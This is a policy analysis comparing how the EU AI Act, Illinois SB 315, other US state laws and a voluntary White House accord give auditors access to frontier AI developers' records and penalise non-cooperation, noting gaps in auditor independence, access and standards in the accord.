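Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to supply documents and information. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model and request access to it, including to its source code. It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request, blocks an evaluation, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

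Under those rules, the Commission can punish an incomplete answer without proving what the missing record contains. The punishment is only for failing to answer fully, and the Commission, like an auditor, would still need other evidence to find that the underlying claim was false.

Large fines also make a refusal more informative. A company that can refuse without a fine may do so over a minor confidentiality concern. A company that refuses when it could cost hundreds of millions of euros is more likely to have something serious to protect. That could still be a valuable training method rather than a violation, so the inference remains uncertain.

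The same applies to developers' statements. If an auditor has to take "We have given you every relevant test" on trust, it is only a written representation. The statement deserves somewhat more weight in reply to a formal request from the Commission, because a false answer can lead to a fine, but the developer may still be honestly mistaken.

Illinois's law falls between the two. It gives the auditor a right to material but no power to enforce that right, and only the attorney general can sue. Penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $1 million on compute every 13 minutes.

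The list of punishable violations includes failing to have an audit "as required" but doesn't separately mention denying access. The attorney general would probably have to argue that an audit done without the necessary material was not done "as required." The developer could reply that the material wasn't reasonably necessary, and a court would have to decide. For many companies, a published finding that they refused access could hurt more than the penalty.

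The power to demand records helps least when the records no longer exist. The Commission can fine a provider for withholding a log, but it can't recover one deleted two years earlier. Rules on which records developers must create and keep would do more than larger fines to make the records complete, and Illinois has few such rules.

### What the accord promises

The White House accord of 29 September is one page long. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it alongside Trump, who called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord isn't legally binding, carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance.

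The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces the main commitments, which come in four layers. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It will also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same thing. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

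The passage on auditors leaves out most of what Illinois specifies:

| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the audit | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices | None; the companies will meet regularly to develop standards |
| Independence | No financial interest, no payment by result, conflicts listed in the report | "Independent", without a definition |
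| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | Not mentioned |
| Readers of the report | The public and two state authorities, with redactions | The board committee |
| Frequency | Every year | Not mentioned |

Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing.

The companies have since agreed on some dates. They met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report. They are to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls, and they aim for the board committee to have met to review compliance.

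The auditor could therefore start a month before there are any standards to audit against. This may be harmless if the auditor spends January planning, but an auditor needs agreed criteria before reaching a conclusion. The task has also changed from September, when the auditor was to assess whether the company's monitoring worked. The White House's December statement describes an auditor hired "to monitor model safety". An auditor who did the monitoring could not give an independent opinion on how well it worked.

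The most detailed criticism comes from Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*), who runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. She argues that the accord never defines who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her example is a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them.

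Desai's proposed remedy needs more caution than her description of the problem, because stricter rules on qualifications and accreditation would probably bring Schellman more business. Her description is easy to confirm from the accord's text. The Illinois Act addresses part of her example by requiring the auditor to list conflicts of interest, but its outright ban covers financial interests and doesn't mention earlier consulting work. Desai also wants reports to state their scope and limitations clearly, which neither the accord nor the Illinois Act explicitly requires.

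### The case for a voluntary arrangement

The accord's clearest advantage is speed. If the companies meet the December dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires any. They could also let those auditors examine training compute or compute allocation, which the Illinois audit mostly leaves out.

The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that voluntary commitments can adapt as AI systems change, while detailed regulation tends to be overly prescriptive and hold back innovation. Companies can choose an auditor with the right skills without waiting for the government to license one. This argument has some merit. An Illinois-style law written in 2023 might have required tests that were obsolete by 2026, and experience under the accord could show lawmakers which audit rules work. The accord says it may make sense to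 turn the commitments into law over time.

The institute also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could punish companies that break a public promise. This would give the accord some force, but only where its promises are specific. A company that hired no auditor would clearly have broken its promise, but one that hired an auditor and withheld every evaluation log might not have, because it never promised access.

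Voluntary auditors also depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine. Krywko quotes Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, who calls placing auditors alongside a company's employees a recipe for "cultural capture". She expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial, not technical. Auditors under the Illinois law would face some of the same pressure because the developer chooses and pays them, but the law bars the developer from making their fee depend on the result.

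### Complying with a heavily qualified report

To comply with the audit rule, a developer in Illinois has to hire a suitable auditor, provide access and publish the report, even if the findings are unfavourable. A report with exceptions on half of its subjects would probably be enough, because it would still describe whether the developer had substantially complied. It is more doubtful that a report disclaiming an opinion on every subject would be enough, since it would lack the first item on the Act's list of contents. The Act makes the auditor responsible for those contents but penalises only the developer, so it is unclear who would be held responsible for the omission.

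The developer would run a bigger risk by promoting such a report. The ban on misleading statements covers claims about compliance with the framework, so saying "we passed our independent audit" could break the law if the auditor had disclaimed a conclusion. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but a developer that had read the disclaimer would struggle to use that exemption.

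California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't require an audit report, so a developer can comply using a framework and reports it writes itself. If it commissions an audit and receives a disclaimer, the disclaimer isn't a violation under either law's reporting rules. A state attorney general could still treat it as a reason to examine what the developer has published more closely.

In the EU, a heavily qualified evaluation might satisfy the Code of Practice's request for outside evaluators, but the Commission could then demand the records the evaluation lists as missing. The FRONTIER Act might also discourage such reports, because a verifier that regularly accepted thin evidence could lose its licence. But a verifier that issued disclaimers too often might lose clients, so the bill's effect would depend on which risk worried verifiers more.

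The accord is the easiest of these commitments to meet. A company could comply with its wording by hiring an auditor, showing them very little, receiving a disclaimer on every question and passing it to the board committee. The committee would at least learn that the auditor had been unable to check the controls, but the company has not promised to tell anyone else.
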